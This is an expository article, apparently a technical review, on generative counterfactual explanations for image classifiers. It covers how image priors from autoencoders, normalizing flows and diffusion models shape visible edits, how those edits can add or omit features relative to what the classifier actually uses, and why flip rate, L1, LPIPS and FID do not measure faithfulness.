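# Image priors in generative counterfactual explanations: visible changes and faithfulness to the classifier

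## Counterfactual images, image priors and faithfulness to a classifier

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a copy of an image, edited slightly so that the classifier assigns it a different, chosen label. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling" might label a portrait "not smiling". A heat map could mark the pixels that contributed most to that label, while a counterfactual image shows what would have to change for the label to become "smiling". If the edited portrait differs only in the raised corners of the mouth, this shows that the classifier responds to mouths. If the mouth is unchanged and the background is brighter, the classifier probably has a fault.

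Searching over raw pixels for the edit usually produces a change that nobody can see. Most current methods therefore add an *image prior*, a built-in preference for some images or edits over others. Today this is mostly a generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Generators make the edits visible, but they can also add features that tend to occur together in their training images. A generator trained on celebrity photographs may add make-up and whiter teeth along with a smile, and the finished picture doesn't show which of these changes mattered to the *target classifier*, the model whose decisions the picture should explain.

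### The smallest change, and why nobody can see it

The usual starting point is a paper about automated decisions and European data protection law. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that a refused loan applicant could use, of the form "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 you would have received the loan". To find such a statement automatically, they keep the classifier's weights fixed and search over its inputs:

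$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate, $f_w$ the classifier and $y'$ the desired output. The squared term is zero when the classifier outputs $y'$, and $d$ penalises any change from the original. In practice, the search runs repeatedly with increasing $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The paper proposes using the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, as $d$, because sums of absolute values favour solutions that change only a few features.

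Even on a small table of law students, where the data coded race as 0 or 1, the unrestricted search proposed students with a race of 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by forcing the value to 0 or 1 and keeping the closer solution. This constraint is a simple prior, since it rules out inputs that cannot occur.

Images have no such simple rule. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same objective for images and point out that the classifier's gradient alone often leads to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier's output changes. The 2017 paper had already called such an image "a counterfactual by a different name".

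Part of the reason is that many small changes add up, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed for linear models. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score raises it by $\epsilon m n$. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values. If the weights have average magnitude 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, which is one step on the 8-bit scale and less than half a percent of the range, the score rises by 7.7. That is enough to take a probability from 2 to 98 percent.

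Deep networks behave similarly in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large image network, with a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Their example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a panda that the network labels a gibbon. It is less certain that near-linearity is the cause in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. Whatever the cause, a search for a counterfactual still finds the invisible solution first.

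Wachter and colleagues attributed adversarial examples partly to the distance functions in use, which suggests that a better distance measure would help. They also suspected that adversarial images lie just outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both accounts and note that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem. Earlier experimenters had flipped the labels of most of their test images by changing a single pixel. That edit is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since printed copies photographed with poor cameras still fool classifiers.

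Browne and Swift attribute the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant and a single pixel value does not. This seems right, and it explains how generators help, since they let a search change mouths and hair instead of individual pixels. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which common methods for producing counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples coincide, and bounds on the distance between their solutions when they don't.

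### Priors from weak to strong

An image prior adds a constraint to the problem. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe the common version as a search for the closest image that changes the classifier's prediction and also lies on the *data manifold*, the small set of pixel arrangements that look like real images of the relevant kind. No one can specify this set exactly, so every method approximates it. The approximations differ in how many edits they rule out and how much image content they can supply by themselves.

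A distance penalty rules out very few changes to the image. Methods that restrict the type of change are somewhat stricter. For instance, some only let the search replace regions of the image with regions from a picture of the target class.

Another approach is to use a *robust classifier*, which is trained on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this training cut one network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and made its weights more localised and easier to interpret. Later work, summarised in *Back to the Feature* (2025), showed that an attack on a robust classifier changes the image in meaningful ways. This approach needs no generator, but it explains only the robust classifier. Most classifiers in use are not robust, and Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations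 with Diffusion Models*, add that robust models are often significantly less accurate than ordinary ones.

Autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) can also serve as image priors. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs. With either model, the search changes the code, and the decoder or generator turns it into an image. The prior is weak if the codes can reproduce nearly any image, because it then rules out very little. Farid and colleagues followed the gradient directly through the code space of a high-quality autoencoder and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Variational autoencoders, whose codes follow a fixed distribution so that new codes also decode to sensible images, tend to produce blurry images, and GANs are often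 unstable to train. Oueslati and colleagues give these as the reasons the field moved to diffusion models.

An *unconditional generator* is a diffusion model trained on images without class labels or captions. It can produce realistic teeth, skin and hair, but it has no built-in way to target a class such as "smiling". A *conditional generator* is trained with labels or captions and can draw the target class without guidance from the classifier. *Back to the Feature* describes a method that puts the name of the target class in the prompt of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. The resulting edit reflects both the classifier's feedback and what the generator had learned about that class.

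He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, do not use a classifier. They train on two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients, separate what the sets share from what is particular to each, and swap only the particular part, using the GAN StyleGAN2 to generate the result. They see independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. It may well be one for studying a disease, but it makes the method unsuitable for studying a classifier.

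Even a strong image prior does not exclude adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues stress that classifiers also have erratic local variations among realistic images. A search confined to the data manifold can therefore still stop at an edit that changes the prediction only because of such a variation. A realistic counterfactual image does not guarantee that the edit matters to the classifier in general.

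### How diffusion models work, and where the classifier enters

A diffusion model learns to take noise out of images. Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. Subtracting the predicted noise gives a rough estimate of the clean image,

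$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and from that estimate the sampler computes a slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$. Repeated from pure noise down to $t=0$, the procedure produces a new picture. To edit an existing picture, a method adds noise only up to some intermediate step, so that the coarse layout survives and fine detail disappears, and then removes the noise again while steering towards the target class. The amount of noise decides how much of the portrait the generator has to redraw.

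The steering rests on a short piece of probability. Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)/p(c)$ for an image $x$ and a class $c$. After taking logarithms and the gradient with respect to the image, $p(c)$ drops out because it does not depend on $x$:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

The term $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ points towards more typical images. It is the prior, and the diffusion model supplies it, because the model's noise prediction equals this gradient up to a known negative factor. The term $\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$ points towards images that a classifier assigns to $c$. The target classifier supplies this term, and using its gradient this way is called *classifier guidance*. A weight $\eta$ sets the strength of the classifier's term. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on half-noised images, so their gradients on such images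 can again be adversarial. The diffusion methods for counterfactuals differ largely in how they work around this problem.

A conditional generator changes the situation, because the identity also runs the other way:

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Both terms on the right come from the generator, so the generator contains an implicit classifier. A sampler can use this implicit classifier to steer towards "smiling" without any input from the target classifier. The finished smile will very likely flip the target classifier anyway, since any reasonable smile classifier labels a convincing smile "smiling". The flip then confirms that the target classifier works on smiles, but it doesn't show which parts of the edit the classifier used.

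A strong prior can also suppress an edit. Oueslati and colleagues built a diffusion model with controls for named attributes and tried to add beards to women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which bearded women are rare. Their model changed the classifier's answer in 1.3 percent of attempts. A comparison method that follows the classifier's gradient changed it in 74.8 percent, but the facial hair looked pasted on. They consider their model's low rate a success because its output is consistent with the data. However, the comparison method's images reveal more about how the classifier treats a beard on a woman's face.

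### Discernible, plausible, faithful

Arguments in this field depend on three properties that are easy to confuse. A *discernible change* is an edit that a person can see and describe. *Plausibility* is how much the edited image looks like real data, regardless of what the classifier uses. *Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an edit shows what the target classifier responds to. An edit can have any one of these properties without the other two.

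An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues produced an edit that was faithful to the classifier but meaningless to people. They trained a logistic regression, a model with a single weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for this model is given exactly by the sign of each weight. The edit therefore nearly reproduces the decision rule, and it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. To a person it looks like speckles with no recognisable relation to 3s or 7s, and the digits it covers no longer look like clean handwriting.

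The suppressed beards are only plausible. The portraits look realistic, but no beard is visible, and in nearly every case the edit did not change the classifier's answer. A red square painted on the forehead of the unsmiling portrait, with no effect on the smile classifier's score, would be only discernible. Anyone could describe the square, but the portrait would look doctored, and the classifier evidently does not use red squares.

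Edits that are discernible and plausible but unfaithful are a problem because they look exactly like good explanations. The images of He and Gori are an extreme case, since they were made without a classifier. More often, an edit mixes changes needed to alter the classifier's output with *prior-driven changes*, which come from the generator and were not needed. Telling them apart by eye can be impossible. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a CelebA classifier for blond hair. In its data, blond hair goes together with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Methods that move along a single direction often change the hair colour and the apparent gender at once. The picture would look the same whether the classifier had picked up gender as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data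 but is irrelevant to the task, or the generator had simply learned that blond hair and being female go together.

Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness should include plausibility. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that it should. They define an edit as having fidelity if it could occur in practice and if the classifier's response to it is strong and not merely a local accident, a test that adversarial examples fail. They still prefer a poor-looking counterfactual that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses to a good-looking one that does not. They also warn against treating the smallest change as a goal in itself. If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is more informative than a faint change to unrelated pixels.

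Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that realism matters for simulating a disease but is not needed to audit a classifier. If a small change with no medical meaning changes the classifier's output from "healthy" to "diseased", the auditor should see that change. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also draws on work that puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

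The two camps are partly answering different questions. A classifier's sensitivity to invisible noise is real and matters for security, but it reveals little about how the classifier sorts ordinary photographs, which is what most people want explained. Using separate terms for the two properties at least lets researchers state which one an experiment measured.

### What the usual scores measure

Papers on counterfactual images report much the same handful of numbers. The ones that recur most are these:

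| Score | What it computes | Why it is not a measure of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of attempts in which the target classifier changes its answer as intended | Invisible noise flips the answer, and so does a smile that the generator drew unaided |
| L1 distance | Sum or average of the absolute pixel differences between original and edit | A small edit can still consist of changes that the classifier did not need |
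| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Difference between two images in the internal features of a pretrained network, weighted to match human judgements | The pretrained network is not the target classifier |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Difference in feature statistics between a set of edited images and a set of real ones | The target classifier plays no part in the calculation |

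Each measure also has smaller defects. Farid and colleagues caution that pixel distances are sensitive to unimportant fine detail. FID gives overly good scores to methods that barely change the image, because an almost unedited photograph is realistic. Many papers therefore report a variant, sFID, which corrects for how close the edited image is to the original.

The scores that Oueslati and colleagues report for smile edits provide little information about where an edit came from. In their method, a switch inside the generator, set from "no smile" to "smile", determines the content of the edit, and a classifier gradient serves only as a mask that marks where the picture may change. In the comparison method, the classifier's gradient shapes the content itself. The switch method flipped 97.9 percent of the portraits and the gradient method 99.8 percent. The switch method did clearly better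 on L1 distance (0.0156 against 0.0227) and slightly better on sFID (11.42 against 11.65, where lower is better). It may well be the better image editor, but its pictures could still be weaker evidence about the classifier, and none of these figures would show that.

Suppose two smile classifiers are equally accurate, but one uses the mouth and the other uses the eyes. If a generator draws the same full smile for both, changing the mouth and eyes together, all four scores could be the same for the two classifiers, even though faithful explanations of them would have to differ. Testing faithfulness therefore requires some independent knowledge of what the classifier uses, or a further intervention that separates the parts of the edit.

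### The same worry in feature visualisation

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to picture what single units inside a network respond to. Their method, feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the image until the chosen unit is strongly active. Without a prior, it fails in the same way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show an image that activates one network's "bell pepper" output but that nobody would recognise as a pepper.

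*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) orders regularisation methods from weak to strong. The weakest options are no regularisation and penalties on high-frequency patterns. Intermediate methods require images to keep their effect when slightly shifted or rotated, and the strongest use learned generators or real examples from the dataset. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but produces images less like those the network receives in use, and strong regularisation does the opposite. Learned priors gave the most photorealistic images but left it unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior. Counterfactual images now raise the same concern, which the paper described years before diffusion methods became dominant.

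More recent experiments put some numbers on it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a diffusion prior to picture features inside DINOv3, a large vision model. Among all image distributions with a given average activation of a feature, they look for the one closest to the prior $p(x)$. With $s(x)$ for the activation and $\beta$ for the strength of the pull, the solution is

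$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, s(x)\big).$$

The gradient of its logarithm is $\nabla_x \log p(x) + \beta\,\nabla_x s(x)$, which has the same form as classifier guidance with a feature in place of a class.

Four human raters scored how clearly sets of pictures conveyed one shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The approach averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for a method that optimises pixels. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues replaced the general prior with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that such explanations "should be understood relative to the chosen prior". Neither score measures whether the pictures were faithful to the feature, so the experiment shows that the explanations depend on the prior, but not how misleading the face-only prior was.

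The more telling test added guidance towards a fixed text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18 while agreement with the prompt rose roughly tenfold, and the images came to show quite different things. This difference in content therefore came from the text guidance.

Kelly and colleagues name three possible sources of any visible change in a counterfactual image: the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's image prior, and artefacts of the optimisation. In a large network, the effects of all three are mixed together in one image, but for a classifier with only two features, one can calculate the prior's contribution by hand.

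## A two-feature classifier in which the effect of a prior can be calculated

Suppose a classifier reduces each image to two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives it the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. One image scores 1 below the threshold for the target class, so a counterfactual edit $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ has to raise its score by 1. In this invented example, unlike in a real network, we can see directly from the weights what the classifier uses and compare an edit with it.

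### The cheapest edit under a prior

The prior is a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature among realistic images, and its off-diagonal entry measures how strongly the two features vary together. The penalty for an edit $\delta$ is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. For uncorrelated features, this is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by its feature's variance, so a change is penalized heavily if the feature varies little among realistic images. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) derives a penalty of this kind, a Mahalanobis distance, from a probability model of the data.

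The search looks for the cheapest edit that is sufficient:

$$\min_\delta\; \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\delta = 1$$

Adding the constraint with a multiplier $2\nu$ and setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \nu w$, or $\delta = \nu\Sigma w$. The constraint then requires $\nu = 1/(w^\top\Sigma w)$, so

$$\delta = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

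Without a prior, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the edit is $w/(w^\top w)$. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives the same result for Euclidean distance, where the closest counterfactual lies along the weight vector. This edit is entirely faithful because it is a scaled copy of the weights. With a prior, the viewer sees $\Sigma w$, which mixes the weights with the statistics of the data.

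The entries of $\Sigma w$ are the covariances between the features and the score, and $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance of the score. The edit therefore shows how much each feature differs, on average, between realistic images whose scores differ by 1. The same expression appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which credits it to work by Haufe and colleagues on interpreting linear models.

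Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, sets $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes. Multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma$ cancels the inverse, so the edit points along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, from one class average towards the other. A person could work out this direction from the data without looking at the classifier.

### A classifier that is most sensitive to noise

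Let feature 1 be the corners of the mouth and feature 2 be faint pixel noise, with $w = (1, 5)$. The classifier is five times as sensitive to the noise as to the mouth, but the noise barely varies in realistic images, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$.

Without the prior, the edit is $(1, 5)/26 \approx (0.038, 0.192)$. The noise accounts for 96 percent of the rise in the score, and a viewer sees no change. With the prior, $\Sigma w = (1, 0.05)$ and $w^\top\Sigma w = 1.25$, which gives $\delta = (0.8, 0.04)$. The mouth moves visibly and accounts for 80 percent of the rise, changing twenty times as much as the noise. A person can describe this edit but would not guess from it that the classifier is more sensitive to noise than to mouths.

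Among realistic images, the score has a variance of 1.25, of which the mouth accounts for 1, again 80 percent. The edit therefore correctly shows how the classifier sorts ordinary portraits, but not how it would respond to noisier pictures from a new camera.

### Additions and omissions

Now let feature 1 be the smile and feature 2 make-up. The classifier uses only the smile, so $w = (1, 0)$. Both variances are 1, and the correlation is 0.9. The edit is $(1, 0)$ without a prior and $(1, 0.9)$ with one. The make-up is a prior-driven change, or *addition* for short. It appears because the prior's penalty is $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$ for a smile alone and 1 for a smile with make-up.

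A classifier with weights $(0, 1)$, which uses only make-up, gets the edit $(0.9, 1)$. The two edits would be hard to tell apart by eye, even though the classifiers use different features. At a correlation of 1, the edits would be identical.

The opposite error is an *omission*, where the classifier uses a feature and the edit does not show it. Take $w = (1, 1)$ with uncorrelated features, and let feature 2 have variance $v$. The edit is

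$$\delta = \left(\frac{1}{1+v},\; \frac{v}{1+v}\right),$$

which tends to $(1, 0)$ as $v$ goes to 0. Without a prior it would be $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the classifier uses only feature 2, so that $w = (0, 1)$, the edit has to be $(0, 1)$ and costs $1/v$. At $v = 0.01$ that is a change of ten standard deviations, and in the limit no affordable edit exists. The beards that the generator of Oueslati and colleagues suppressed are a similar case.

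An edit can also leave out a feature that varies a good deal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a two-feature problem in which feature 1 carries the class signal plus noise, and feature 2 carries only noise that correlates with the noise in feature 1. The best classifier subtracts some of feature 2 to reduce the noise in feature 1, much as one might subtract the brightness of the background to correct for lighting. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, as in one of the paper's plots, the optimal weights are about $(0.70, -0.71)$. Yet the second entry of $\Sigma w$ is exactly zero, so an edit under this prior does not change feature 2.

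Wilming and colleagues consider that zero correct, because they call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the label. They fault the Euclidean counterfactual by the same standard, because it always changes feature 2 when the noise is correlated. Someone auditing the classifier would reverse both judgments, because the classifier does use feature 2, with a weight of −0.71, and changing the background alone would change the score.

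### Undoing one change at a time

There is a simple check for additions. Take the finished edit, return one feature to its original value, keep the rest, and compute the score again. If the score holds, the classifier did not need that change. The results for the cases above, with a faultless edit for comparison, are these:

| Case | Weights | Edit with the prior | Rise in score left after undoing feature 1 | Rise in score left after undoing feature 2 |
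|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to noise | (1, 5) | (0.8, 0.04) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Addition | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1 |
| Omission, with $v$ near 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 (nothing to undo) |
| Faultless, no correlation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 (nothing to undo) |

The check detects the added make-up, because removing it does not reduce the edit's effect on the classifier. It misses the omission of feature 2, because the last two rows have the same edit and the same results even though one classifier depends on that feature and the other ignores it. Telling them apart requires changing feature 2 deliberately. That takes a prior weak enough to allow the change, or an independent reason to suspect the feature, such as a shortcut that the experimenters planted.

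The check even recovers the weights in the noise case, since $0.8/0.8 = 1$ and $0.2/0.04 = 5$. On a real image, someone would first have to notice the change of 0.04.

The check also assumes that the features act separately. Suppose the score is the larger of the two features, and an edit raises both from 0 to 1. Undoing either change alone leaves the score at 1, so both look like additions, but undoing both returns it to 0. For a non-linear classifier, the check must therefore also undo changes in combination.

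### A generator's Jacobian in place of the covariance matrix

Nobody can write down $\Sigma$ for photographs, but a generator contains something that does the same job. Let $g$ turn a code $z$ into an image $x = g(z)$, and let $J$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. By the chain rule, a step along the gradient of the classifier $f$ in code space is $\Delta z = \lambda J^\top\nabla_x f$, where $\lambda$ is the step size. The image then changes by approximately $J\Delta z$:

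$$\Delta x \approx \lambda\, JJ^\top\,\nabla_x f$$

A step taken directly on the pixels would be $\lambda\nabla_x f$, so the two steps differ only by the factor $JJ^\top$. If the generator is linear and its codes follow a standard normal distribution, $JJ^\top$ equals $\Sigma$, the covariance of the images it produces. If the classifier is also linear, its gradient is $w$, and every step is in the direction $\Sigma w$. Stopping once the score has risen by 1 gives the edit from the two-feature example, without an explicit penalty on distance.

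*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this relation. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The main generator is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose code has as many entries as the image has pixel values, so every image has exactly one code and encoding loses no information. The method encodes the image, follows the gradient of the target class in code space until the classifier reaches a chosen confidence, and decodes the result.

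The paper's theoretical argument assumes that real images fill only a thin layer around the data manifold. A well-trained flow must put nearly all its probability into that layer, so it must squeeze its codes in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. As the layer gets thinner, the components of $JJ^\top$ in those directions shrink to zero, which removes the matching part of the classifier's gradient from the step. The paper proves a similar result for autoencoders and GANs, under the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all of the data.

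In the two-feature example, this corresponds to letting the variance of the noise go to zero. The same shrinkage removes adversarial noise and causes omissions. Dombrowski and colleagues see little loss in this, because the classifier's training images all lie on the manifold, so its gradient in other directions is ill-specified. That explains why the response to changes in those directions is arbitrary, but the classifier still responds to them, and this matters once inputs stop resembling the training data.

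### What the experiments measured

The first test used points along a helix in three-dimensional space, with the upper half as one class and the lower half as the other. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps on the coordinates and 0.01 for steps in code space.

Dombrowski and colleagues edited images until a classifier assigned the target class with 99 percent confidence, taking handwritten fours to nines, dark-haired CelebA portraits to blond, and healthy chest X-rays to enlarged heart. Code-space edits closed the top of the four, lightened the hair and brightened the centre of the chest. Pixel-space edits reached the same confidence with what looked like unstructured noise. On CelebA, the average pixel distance from the original was 2.84 for the pixel-space edits and 19.10 for the code-space edits, but the distance between codes was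 473.72 for the pixel-space edits and 138.35 for the code-space edits. For a linear invertible generator, the squared distance between codes equals the penalty $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so these figures show that the prior penalizes a large change of hair colour less than a little noise in real images.

Another test applied the edits to classifiers that had played no part in making them. The code-space edits transferred to separately trained support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier, much better than the pixel-space edits did. This is good evidence that the code-space edits contain real features of the target class, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because additions transfer too. In the make-up example, the edit $(1, 0.9)$ raises the score of a classifier that uses only make-up by 0.9, whereas the faithful edit $(1, 0)$ does not raise it.

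The same doubt applies to the paper's comparison with an earlier method by Joshi and colleagues, which also follows the gradient in code space but penalises the difference from the original. A larger penalty kept the edits closer to the original image, but they carried over less well. Some of that decline could be due to the edits being more faithful. In the make-up example, adding ten times the squared pixel change to the cost changes the edit from $(1, 0.9)$ to about $(1, 0.31)$, which is more faithful but has less effect on the make-up classifier.

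Dombrowski and colleagues also give an example of something counterfactuals can reveal but heat maps cannot. If all the circles in a dataset are twice as large as the squares, a classifier may use size instead of shape, and its counterfactuals would then show larger squares and smaller circles. But a generator trained on the same data has no examples of large squares. Under a strong prior, it is likely to turn a small square into a large circle, whether the classifier uses size or shape. Shrinking that circle and classifying it again would show which feature the classifier uses.

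When they replaced the flow with a GAN on CelebA, backgrounds also changed, which they attributed to imperfect encoding and the quality of the GAN. Some of these changes could equally be additions, and restoring the original background would show whether the classifier's decision depended on them.

### Curved manifolds and non-linear classifiers

The two-feature example has a single $\Sigma$ for all images. A real generator is curved, so $JJ^\top$, and with it the prior, changes from one image to the next and over the course of a long edit. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) object in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that diffeomorphic counterfactuals treat code space as flat, so the search often strays to implausible or adversarial images. Their objection does not contradict the theorems, which concern small steps in a well-trained generator with a very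 thin layer of data.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) corrects for curvature by measuring steps in a geometry that the decoder induces. If we ignore a term for the decoder's uncertainty, this replaces $JJ^\top$ with $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$, which projects the classifier's gradient onto the surface of images that the generator can produce. If $J$ is square and invertible, the projection is the identity matrix, so the additions would vanish from the two-feature example but the invisible noise would return.

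Zaher and colleagues instead measure distance in the features of robust networks, and start from a path to a real image of the target class. They do this partly because some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, and projecting onto it cannot remove those. Their method may avoid more of these examples, but the edit can also depend on the robust network and the chosen image.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the two-feature example contains no such local irregularities. Bender and colleagues note that diffeomorphic counterfactuals and several diffusion methods have no mechanism against these irregularities. Those diffusion methods also suppress the part of the gradient that does not align with the data manifold, because they pass the gradient back through the denoising steps.

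## Unconditional diffusion models as a filter: DiME, ACE and edits confined to a region

A diffusion model can filter an image directly, although it has no compact code to search. If we add some noise to an image and use the model to remove it, details that are unlikely in a realistic picture tend to vanish too, including adversarial noise. DiME and ACE, two methods from the same group in Caen, use this filter to turn a classifier's gradient into visible edits. Their diffusion models are unconditional, so any push towards "smiling" has to come from the target classifier.

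### DiME: guidance computed on clean images

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a diffusion model on the CelebA portraits without their labels. To edit a portrait $x$, DiME adds noise up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it again in 60 steps. At each step the generator predicts a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly less noisy image. DiME shifts the mean against the gradient of a loss $L$ before it draws that image:

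$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

The loss has three weighted terms. The first falls as the classifier's score for the target class rises. The second penalises differences between the edit and the original in the features of VGG19, a pretrained image network, and the third penalises differences in their pixels.

Gradients on the noisy image $z_t$ are unreliable, so at each of its 60 outer steps DiME uses the generator to denoise $z_t$ completely, without guidance, and computes the gradient on the resulting clean image $x_t$. Each denoising takes up to 60 inner steps, so a single portrait requires about 1,800 runs of the generator.

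The gradient still has to get from $x_t$ back to $z_t$. An exact calculation would pass it back through all the inner steps, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the noising formula for $x_t$, which gives the approximation

$$\nabla_{z_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} L.$$

This shortcut replaces the generator's Jacobian with a single number. The classifier's gradient therefore enters the image unfiltered, including its adversarial part, which the generator can remove only in the remaining steps. If the final image does not change the classifier's decision, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classification term.

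Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with simpler variants on a small set of portraits. They computed the pixel distances over successful edits only:

| Variant | Flip rate | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without any guidance | 8.6% | 0.0492 |
| Gradient computed on the noisy image | 19.7% | 0.0454 |
| Gradient of the original image at every step | 70.0% | 0.0624 |
| DiME | 97.9% | 0.0430 |

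The first row is good evidence that the class features come from the classifier, because the generator alone rarely produces them. Measured by the distances, however, noising and denoising without a classifier changed the portraits slightly more than DiME did, even though nothing in that variant steered them toward a smile. We can therefore infer very little from the size of a DiME edit about how much of it the classifier caused.

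### What an unconditional generator still imposes

Some of the changes the generator introduces are easy to recognise. DiME fails to reproduce the exact shape of pendants and hands, for example, but these distortions are unlikely to be mistaken for features the classifier uses to detect a smile. Changes to correlated features are harder to attribute. When DiME turned men into women, it added heavy make-up and lipstick, and Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that the classifier mainly relies on these. It may, but a generator trained on CelebA has also learned, even without labels, that make-up and female faces go together. Jeanneret and colleagues also report two edits from women to men in which removing the make-up was enough to flip the classifier's decision. This is better evidence that the classifier relies on make-up, provided that little else in the face changed.

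They also proposed a score for such cases. Earlier papers counted how many facial attributes an edit changed and preferred low counts, which penalizes a method for correctly revealing that a classifier uses several correlated attributes. Their *correlation difference* instead measures, for each attribute, the gap between how strongly it correlates with the target attribute in the dataset's labels and how strongly the two change together in the edits. The score is the sum of these gaps, so lower is better. DiME scored 2.30, and DiVE, an older autoencoder method, scored 2.36.

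This score compares the edits with the data, not with the classifier. When smiles and make-up correlate at 0.9 and the classifier uses only the smile, an edit that adds make-up scores better than the faithful edit that leaves it out.

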